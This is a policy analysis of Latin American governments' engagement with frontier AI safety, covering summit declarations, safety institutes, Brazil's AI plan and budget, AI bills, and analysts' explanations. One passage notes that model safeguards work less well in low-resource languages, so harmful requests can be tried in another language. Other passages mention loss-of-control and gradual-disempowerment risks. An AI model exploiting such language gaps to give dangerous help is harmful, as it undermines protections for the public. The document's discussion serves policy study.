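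Costa Rica had asked in the Compact talks whether governments should develop some technologies at all, and later wanted rules for military and civilian autonomous systems with "transformative capabilities". This wording comes closer to describing frontier models than El Salvador's does, but Costa Rica proposed no treaty on them and set no red lines.

Mexico has already made a case for such a treaty that is not specific to weapons, though it has not applied that case to civilian AI. In 2024 it wrote that treaties give a sense of commitment and certainty that other instruments lack, let all states participate equally, and prevent the fragmentation that comes from separate national rules.

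## Institutions, laws and budgets at home

Brazil, Chile and Mexico each endorsed a summit text under which developers should test frontier models. None appears to have set up a public body that could run such tests. Brazil's plans are the best documented, and most of the money in them is for business and computing.

### The network of testing institutes

No Latin American government was among the founders of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States founded it in November 2024 so that their testing bodies could compare methods.

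A year later the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British had dropped "Safety" from their own institute's name ten months before the network did the same. The network still had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by AISI, the British institute.

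By the Seoul meeting, the members had finished their first guidance for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose a benchmark, how to make two evaluations comparable, and how to draw out a model's full ability so that tests do not underrate it. Brazilian and Chilean researchers can use the guidance, but their governments had no part in writing it. Chile's government had complained about this kind of exclusion in its 2024 AI policy.

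The membership partly reflects attendance at the leaders' session in Seoul in May 2024. Every member except Kenya had taken part, and no Latin American government had. Members did not need a working institute to join. A CSIS table from October 2024, reprinted by the Brazilian think tank CEBRI, shows no institute yet for Kenya, Australia or France. It is not publicly known whether any Latin American government asked to join.

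### The proposal for a Brazilian institute

Brazil had no AI safety institute in 2025, when CEBRI published a report with a design for one. ITS Rio, a research institute on technology and society, wrote the report with CEBRI's support, and Microsoft paid for part of it. Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and Huawei are all member organisations of CEBRI.

The proposed body, called an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute, would do research, write technical guidelines and connect Brazilian organisations with institutes abroad. It would advise governments and companies but have no power to regulate them. Most existing institutes cannot regulate either, so this limit is not good evidence of Microsoft's influence, even though a company that sells AI models has an obvious interest in it.

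The more unusual feature is the institute's independence from the state. The first institutes are government bodies. After the new American administration put the US institute under review, the authors concluded that an organisation run by a single actor can quickly lose its independence. They preferred a board drawn from several sectors, like Brazil's Internet Steering Committee. They admitted that such boards are slow and that officials may find it harder to take part formally. An institute outside the state might also fit poorly into a network of government bodies, although the authors wanted it to work with that network.

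They gave several reasons for adding "opportunities" to the name:

- Critics of the first institutes thought that they had reduced safety to existential threats and drawn attention away from bias, fairness and competitiveness.
- The Paris summit had moved the international discussion towards innovation and investment.
- Governments have many tools for handling risk, such as benchmarks and stress tests, but few for promoting innovation beyond funding it or cutting red tape.
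- Brazil needed evidence about where AI could be useful as much as evidence about its dangers, and it had too few experts to supply either.

They also worried that vagueness about "safety" and "security" would let governments treat AI policy as a national security matter, at the expense of development. This concern applies a version of the inequality framing to the design of an institution.

A draft of the paper was discussed with more than 40 researchers in Paris in February 2025 and with more than 25 people in Brazil a month later, two thirds of them from government organisations. One suggestion from these meetings, at odds with the paper's title, was that the institute should keep to safety and risk and organise its work around "AI red lines". The examples were bans on mass surveillance and social scoring, uses of AI that governments can already prohibit, rather than limits on dangerous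 capabilities.

The proposal lists testing frontier models among the activities of the first institutes but does not commit the Brazilian one to it. A body that both tests AI and promotes its adoption would also have a conflict of interest, which the proposal does not resolve. The British and American institutes face a milder form of this problem, since their governments also want AI industries.

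### Inmetro's AI centre

Brazil's closest equivalent to a testing institute is the *Artificial Intelligence Center* at Inmetro, the national metrology agency, which checks that products meet safety and quality standards. The American institute also began in a metrology agency. The centre's mission is to advance AI so that Brazilians "can safely use products and services" that contain it. It offers proficiency tests, joint research with companies, free courses and a laboratory network. Industry is to guide its strategic objectives, and Inmetro wants ministries, companies, universities and the international metrology bureau on its advisory committee.

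The centre has described two projects. In the first, a company submits software that marks out regions of the heart on MRI scans, and the centre runs it on a set of test images and reports how far the results differ from a reference version. The second deals with attacks on the power grid in which someone gets between a controller and its equipment and falsifies the signals.

Both are safety work in the ordinary sense, and both use narrow systems whose results can be checked against a right answer. A general-purpose model has no reference image, and testers have to guess what it might be able to do. Still, Inmetro's staff already know how to make measurements comparable between laboratories, and much of the network's guidance covers this. Participants in the ITS consultations suggested building on the agency for that reason.

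### Where Brazil's AI money goes

In March 2024, President Lula asked for a national AI plan, and officials drafted it in four months. The final version, MCTI's *Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan* (2025), projects R$23.03 billion of investment from 2024 to 2028 through credit, public funds and private co-investment.

| Heading | Planned for 2024–28 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI for business innovation | R$13.79 billion | 59.9% |
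| Infrastructure and AI development | R$5.79 billion | 25.2% |
| AI for better public services | R$1.76 billion | 7.6% |
| Training and public awareness | R$1.15 billion | 5.0% |
| Immediate projects in health, farming and other fields | R$435.04 million | 1.9% |
| Regulation and governance | R$103.25 million | 0.4% |

The plan has no heading for safety research. The closest item is Action 51, a planned National Center for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI, which would study the risks, security and reliability of AI. It comes under regulation and governance and has no budget of its own. It shares that heading's R$103 million with four other actions: guides to responsible AI, an observatory that collects statistics, a research network on governance, and another network to prepare Brazilians for international debates. Even the full R$103 million would be 0.4% of the plan's budget.

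Action 51 is a commitment to study risk, which is more than a signature. But its description refers to transparency, auditing and public confidence, and has none of the four marks. Elsewhere, the MCTI plan lists "the mitigation of global risks" among the reasons for countries to cooperate, but doesn't specify which risks.

The plan's other spending includes a supercomputer that officials want to be among the world's most powerful. The plan describes it as a tool for research and national autonomy, but researchers could also use it for safety work by examining openly released models, which requires no company's permission.

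### Could Brazil afford an institute?

Lack of money is a weak explanation for why Brazil has no institute, given the costs that CEBRI took from CSIS's 2024 table.

| Institute | Budget |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 10 million Singapore dollars a year (US$7.5 million), 2023–27 |
| South Korea | 10–20 billion won a year (US$7.2–14.4 million), expected from 2025 |
| United States | US$10 million in fiscal year 2024 |
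| Canada | 50 million Canadian dollars (US$36.5 million), period unknown |
| United Kingdom | More than £50 million a year (over US$65 million), 2024–30 |

At about 5.5 reais to the US dollar, five years of an institute like Singapore's would cost about R$206 million. That is about 0.9% of the R$23 billion in Brazil's AI plan, but twice the plan's entire budget for regulation and governance, so officials would have had to move money from another heading. They could not move all of the R$23 billion, since part of it is credit and private money, but the infrastructure heading alone is 28 times the institute's cost.

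In early 2025 the French government grouped existing bodies for cybersecurity, computer science and metrology under the name of an institute, which was cheaper than creating a new legal entity. Brazil has agencies and universities that could be grouped in the same way.

Staff may be harder to find than money. The Brazilian plan cites a projected shortage of 530,000 computing professionals between 2021 and 2025, and it pays salary supplements to stop AI specialists from leaving. People who can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities are even scarcer. Access is another obstacle, because companies decide who may examine a model before its release. Brazil has a large market, but companies have less reason to open their models to a government that has neither a large market nor power over them.

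The objection is stronger for Honduras or Paraguay, where several million dollars a year would compete with basic services. A more reasonable version of it is that other needs come first. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Latin America, Africa and Asia. A ministry that sees such figures may well spend any additional money on adoption, but that would be a choice of priorities rather than a limit set by the budget.

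### Brazil's AI bill and the 2026 elections

Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024. It would create a national system for AI regulation, with an authority that could write standards, audit companies and punish them for breaking the rules.

The text that senators passed covers general-purpose and generative systems with "systemic risk", a category also used in the EU's AI Act. Developers would have to document tests for foreseeable risks, and the steps taken to reduce them, before putting such a system on the market. The bill therefore has the first and fourth of the four marks, more than any text that Brazil negotiated as chair of the G20 or BRICS. It defines systemic risk by significant effects on fundamental rights, whereas the Bletchley signatories were concerned with catastrophe and control, but a duty to test would be useful for both concerns.

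The bill is not law, and the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, may change it. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote, saying that deputies were still working on the text and needed to talk to the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). In July the vote was delayed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Meanwhile, companies had no general AI law to follow, but they did have to follow strict rules from the electoral court.

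The bill was still in the Chamber on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The delay is the clearest documented effect of the 2026 elections on Brazilian AI policy.

Frontier models do not seem to have held up the bill. At a debate in August, officials and specialists wanted the law to protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation (Senado Notícias, *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate*, 2026). This was only one debate, but the BRICS countries also demanded payment for copyrighted work in their statement.

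### Chile's policy and bill

Chile's updated national policy runs until 2031 and has three parts, which cover enabling factors such as skills and computing, development and adoption, and governance and ethics. The government listed dozens of objectives under them, including new ones on the climate, children, cultural heritage, inclusion and disinformation. The section on a safe digital environment treats AI as a matter of cybersecurity and cyberdefence. None of the objectives is about testing general-purpose models or preventing severe harm from them.

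The policy also lists what Chile has built since 2021, including the National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) and a project with nine organisations to apply ethical standards to algorithms. The country still lacked its own high-performance computing for AI. The policy does not assign CENIA a testing programme, though it would be an obvious host for one.

In May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, President Gabriel Boric's government sent Chile's Congress an AI bill that sorts systems by risk. It would ban some uses, impose duties on high-risk ones, and place few or no rules on the rest. The approach suits software that scores job applicants or reads X-rays, because a regulator can judge the use. It works less well for a model that has dangerous abilities whatever purpose a company sells it for. The lower house passed the bill in 2025 and sent it to the Senate. Its progress since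 then is unclear.

José Antonio Kast succeeded Boric in March 2026, and there appears to be no documented change to the policy or the bill since. The policy has outlasted one earlier change of president. Sebastián Piñera's government published the first version in 2021, and Boric's kept its ten-year term. Chile endorsed the New Delhi text three weeks before Kast took office, so the endorsement is not evidence of his government's position.

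### Experts for the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley backed a scientific report on advanced AI, with Yoshua Bengio as chair, and nominated experts to advise him. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, listed the same three nominees from Latin America:

- Brazil: André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho, a professor at the University of São Paulo's institute of mathematics and computer sciences
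- Chile: Raquel Pezoa Rivera, an academic at the Federico Santa María Technical University
- Mexico: José Ramón López Portillo, from the company Q Element in 2024 and LobsterTel in 2025

Brazil, Chile and Mexico were still among the nominating countries in February 2026. Their nominees gave technical feedback on chapters about biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which has linked the three governments to frontier-safety research since 2024. The link required little of the governments, because the nominees were two academics and a businessman, whose comments committed no ministry. Kenya and the United States nominated government officials in 2025. According to the UK government's notice about the panel, *International AI Safety Report*, members were also to promote the findings in their own countries. There is no public record of how the three Latin American nominees did so.

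The same notice indicates that Mexico was probably invited to the Bletchley summit and did not attend. The UK government described the panel as drawn from the 30 nations invited to the summit, and Mexico is one of the 30. This also makes CSIS's claim that Seoul used the same invitation list more credible, and makes it more plausible that Brazil was invited to Seoul.

The International AI Safety Report has moved away from the subjects Brazil cares about most. The 2025 edition had sections on the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment and copyright. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left broader concerns to others, including the UN's Scientific Panel. A Brazilian official looking for evidence on market concentration would now find more of it in the UN panel's work.

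Separately from the governments' nominees, Bengio also chose senior advisers from the region, Teresa Ludermir of the Federal University of Pernambuco and Álvaro Soto of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile. Ludermir is also on the UN panel, as is the Mexican computer scientist Carlos Coello Coello, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Soto directs CENIA, and he and Loreto Bravo, Chile's member of the UN panel, sat on the expert committee for Chile's AI policy. Chile's ministries thus had access to people who could have advised them on frontier risks, although Soto may have joined Bengio's report only after the committee finished its work.

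## How analysts explain the summit record

Latin American governments have seldom explained why they endorsed some summit texts and not others, so researchers and campaigners have had to infer their motives. Some think the governments take severe risk seriously but put access and present harms first. Others think they signed out of courtesy, or that Northern hosts kept them out of the drafting. Advocates of frontier safety think the governments underrate a danger that would reach their countries too. These views are compatible, and several analysts hold more than one. None of the analysts appears to have interviewed the officials who decided whether to sign.

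### Severe risk, but after present harms

*Briefing sobre a Cúpula de Impacto de IA de 2026* (Zanatta, 2025), a guide to the New Delhi summit, makes the fullest argument about priorities. Rafael Zanatta, who co-directs Data Privacy Brasil, objects to centring global governance on the possibility that frontier models could cause a catastrophe, though he does not deny that possibility. He argues that this focus narrows the meaning of "safety" and pushes aside harms that people already suffer where institutions are weak, such as discriminatory algorithms, excessive surveillance and exclusion from public programmes. On this view, safety depends on the institution that uses a system as well as on the model, since a welfare agency can cut off poor families with software that passes every laboratory test.

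Zanatta relied on research by the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi and on two preparatory meetings in India. At one of them, his organisation proposed extending "AI safety" to the people who label data and moderate content, often with little protection from violent or traumatic material. It also wanted the term to cover elections, because a flood of synthetic content can distort public debate even if no single fake does much damage. Lula's list of dangers in New Delhi three months later had a similar emphasis, as did the priorities that Brazilian digital-rights groups set for the Paris summit. In ARTIGO 19's *AI Action Summit temas prioritarios* (2025), the groups asked for limits on concentrated ownership and global measures against the economic power of large technology companies.

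A small survey gives this reading some support. For *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues (2026) surveyed 17 diplomats, officials, academics and other experts, and also interviewed some specialists. In the survey, 82% of respondents chose six or higher on a ten-point scale of worry about catastrophic AI risk. Of seven kinds of risk, they rated military use the most severe and loss of control the least, but 59% still rated the severity of loss of control as high or very high. These results are consistent with respondents accepting the danger but ranking it below others.

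The survey has limits besides its size. Ebner and colleagues counted large-scale disinformation and economic disruption as catastrophic risks, so a high score may not reflect concern about frontier models. Many respondents also worked outside Latin America. Of those who worked on the region (probably nine people, judging by the percentages), 44% named critical infrastructure, organised crime and misinformation as the most urgent cross-border issues.

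Zanatta is a well-informed but not independent source on Brazilian thinking. He writes that Data Privacy Brasil helped, more or less directly, to shape the São Luís Declaration and Brazil's position on the BRICS statement, so those texts are only partly independent evidence for his account.

The main problem with explaining Brazil's record by its priorities is that even a low priority should get a brief mention or a small budget line. Severe harm from frontier models is missing altogether from the texts Brazil negotiated as chair and has no heading in its national AI plan. The explanation therefore fits Brazil's civil society better than its government. A ministry paper that discussed loss of control and then argued for dealing with access first would strengthen the explanation considerably.

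### Signing as courtesy

Zanatta also calls the summits a "diplomatic fair" (*feira diplomática*), where states bargain with one another, including over who will host the next summit. If so, a declaration partly commemorates the event, and endorsing it is a courtesy.

TEDIC thought the Paris text more symbolic than practical, with vague measures that nobody could enforce. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the leaked draft "vague" and "fluffy". These judgements of the wording show that signing committed a government to little, but a government can sincerely agree with a vague text.

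*How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* (Dias, 2026) provides the best evidence about a particular government. Citing the technology site CircleID, Dias writes that Lula was reluctant to sign the New Delhi Declaration but eventually endorsed it. During the same visit, Brazil and India signed agreements on critical minerals and digital technology and set a trade target of $20 billion over five years. Refusing the host's declaration that week would have been awkward, but Dias does not give this as Lula's reason, and the report of his reluctance is second-hand.

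Courtesy may also make endorsements short-lived. Levy Daniel (2025), in *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*, warns that a new administration in the region may completely disregard what the previous one agreed to. She was writing about regional declarations, but the summit declarations also lack any mechanism to make governments keep to them.

This reading applies equally to the earlier summits. If Brazil's signature in New Delhi is weak evidence that it was content to leave out the UN, its signature at Bletchley is equally weak evidence that it worried about catastrophe. Most of the apparent retreat from frontier safety would then disappear, because there would have been little commitment to begin with.

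The United States and Britain declined to sign in Paris, which counts against the view that governments signed out of courtesy. Chile also did more than courtesy required when it helped found the public-interest platform. Records of Latin American officials arguing over draft wording would weaken that view further, but no government has published any.

### Northern invitations, agendas and expertise

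Scholars most often explain the record by exclusion. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) argue that talent, computing power, investment and English-language teaching are concentrated in a few countries, whose companies set standards that others have to adopt. The same countries then lead the meetings that write the rules. Okolo and Raji do not consider governments included if they merely "sign onto agreements after they have been drafted". They base this on earlier research and a review of who took part in conventions, sets of principles and summits.

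In *Regulação Global da Inteligência Artificial*, published in a Brazilian international-relations journal, Schwether and Pagliari (2025) mapped the main agreements and agencies and similarly concluded that technologically advanced countries shape the norms. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) confirms that the host has usually decided who takes part in the summits.

In June 2026 Celso Amorim, Lula's chief foreign-policy adviser, called Latin America and Europe bystanders in the AI race between the United States and China, according to The Star's *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race* (2026). Europeans hosted two of the four summits and wrote the best-known AI law, so Amorim was describing exclusion from building the technology rather than from the diplomacy.

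Civil society groups have documented a third kind of exclusion, that of civil society itself. According to Zanatta, the summits have no formal procedure for hearing these groups, so they must seek a voice through think tanks and foreign ministries. Visas and travel costs also made it harder for them to reach New Delhi. TEDIC complained that governments negotiated the Paris statement without consulting civil society or academics. It later took part in a series of meetings with more than 500 participants and about 120 speakers. The meetings' preliminary conclusion, reported in TEDIC's *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, was that corporate and government interests from the North had "captured" the summits from Bletchley to Paris. The meetings recruited people who already wanted underrepresented groups to have more say, so the turnout is evidence of how widely campaigners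 share this view, not of its accuracy.

Attendance figures alone do not show whether exclusion has ended. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (2026) gives 600,000 participants for the New Delhi summit in February 2026, where the organisers also ran a public expo, and little more than 1,000 for Paris. Although New Delhi had the largest crowd and a Southern host, Brazil failed to get the UN into the declaration there. Research ICT Africa welcomed the summit's wider agenda but asked what 88 endorsements meant for governance led by the Global South. Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* concludes that participation has to extend to setting agendas and making decisions.

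The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is evidence against exclusion as a complete explanation. Okolo and Raji themselves record that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in negotiating the treaty. None of the five had signed it by July 2025, although Uruguay has done so since.

The other case is closer to frontier safety. In October 2024, ministers and officials from 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries met in Montevideo, adopted a declaration on AI and approved a roadmap for the following year. No Northern government had chosen the meeting's subject. Levy Daniel found that the roadmap did not address AI safety and that most of the region's AI bills were too vague on safety to be of much use, with Brazil's as the exception.

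A defender of the exclusion reading could reply that expertise was also concentrated in the Global North, and that a ministry without specialists will not think of adding loss of control to an agenda. This is plausible for Honduras or Paraguay but harder to accept for Chile, which had specialists on its AI policy committee. Levy Daniel takes a middle position, arguing that the region should address safety more in its own texts and that the network of safety institutes should admit Latin American regional bodies.

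### A danger the region would share

Safety advocates think governments have misjudged the risk itself. Their most detailed case is the 2026 essay *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, by a Brazilian who helped found the International Panel on the Information Environment, a research body. The author mapped the region's laws, research groups and funders, and found that lawmakers had copied the European Union's rules on harmful uses of AI but left out its rules for the most powerful models. None of the bills addresses loss of control over AI or sets a compute threshold, an amount of training computing power above which extra duties apply.

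The argument that the region is exposed has three steps:

1. Safeguards on AI models work less well in languages with little training data, and English-language fixes often fail to carry over. Someone who wants dangerous help can therefore try another language.
2. Public-health and biological databases in the region are poorly protected, so an AI-assisted intruder could steal material useful for a biological attack.
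3. The damage would cross borders, in both directions.

There is some regional evidence for the first step. MiJaBench, an English and Portuguese test developed at the Federal University of Goiás, measures whether models refuse harmful requests aimed at different minority groups. Its developers found that refusal rates could vary sharply depending on the group named. This shows that safeguards against hate speech are uneven, but the test does not cover help with weapons, so applying the finding to weapons remains an inference.

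In the essay, the Brazilian author also tries to connect the frontier AI debate to the region's older worries. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) described "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI makes their participation unnecessary, even if no system seizes power. The Brazilian author thinks Latin Americans will recognise this, because writers on dependency have long described how foreign control of infrastructure erodes a country's ability to decide for itself.

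The comparison is useful but limited. Brazil could escape dependency by owning its own models and data centres, but its people would still lose influence if Brazilian firms and ministries handed their decisions to those models. Lula's remedy, a fairer distribution of the technology, addresses dependency but could speed up that loss of influence.

Advocates also respond to the fear that safety will slow development. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that spending on safety supports lasting innovation. The founders of a regional network of safety groups see a lack of awareness as part of the problem in *LANAIS Latin American Network for AI Safety kick off*, and want to teach more people about alignment.

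Critics such as Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres object that talk of existential risk takes money and attention from people whom AI already harms. The Brazilian essayist rejects their conclusion but takes the criticism seriously. The essayist adds that most of the money for safety work in the region comes from American philanthropy linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and estimates that the main funder, Open Philanthropy, has given roughly $800,000. Local institutions may not want to look like branches of someone else's project.

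Whether governments "underrate" the danger also depends on how likely it is, which the advocates mostly assume rather than establish. A state with no influence over the developers might judge the risk correctly and still spend its effort elsewhere. The essay concedes that Latin American countries have little leverage over computing power, model access or the rules for releasing models. An official assessment that weighed loss of control and judged it remote would show that a government had disagreed with the advocates, not neglected the risk, but no such assessment has come to light.

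### What the word counts can settle

Counting words or topics across all the summit and UN texts would help to test these explanations, but nobody seems to have published such a study. The closest is *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026), which covers 13 documents issued between 2018 and 2025 by the EU, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe. A legal researcher coded six of them by hand, and a program called BERTopic grouped similar sentences in all 13 into topics, which the team named. Together the two methods yielded 157 concepts, which the team sorted into ten themes.

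Golpayegani and colleagues studied how institutions define successful AI, and their results cannot show whether Latin American governments moved away from frontier safety. Eight of their 13 documents come from the EU, and none is a summit declaration. Their UN document is an advisory body's report, which governments did not negotiate line by line. *Artificial Intelligence in Focus*, by Rodrigues, Pigatto and Nóvoa, compares the BRICS statement with a declaration by the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online. That comparison also omits the summits.

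CEPA's *AI summitry growth beats safety* describes a shift from "risk" and "safety" at Bletchley to growth in New Delhi. Northern governments had begun to drop the word "safety" before the New Delhi summit. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, found no use of it in the G7's 2025 statement on AI and prosperity. All seven G7 countries had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and none lacked invitations or expertise, so an explanation that applies only to Latin America cannot account for the change.

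In Paris, one of those partners may have asked for the omission. RUSI cites a Times report that the United States had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, the environment or the UN. The published statement mentions the environment and the UN, so the French hosts evidently cared enough to keep those subjects but not severe risk.

Zanatta wants civil society groups to compare successive drafts of the summit declarations and publish which proposals the negotiators adopted, diluted or ignored. This would be a better test than counting words in the final texts, because it could show whether the hosts refused wording that Latin American delegations proposed or the delegations proposed nothing.
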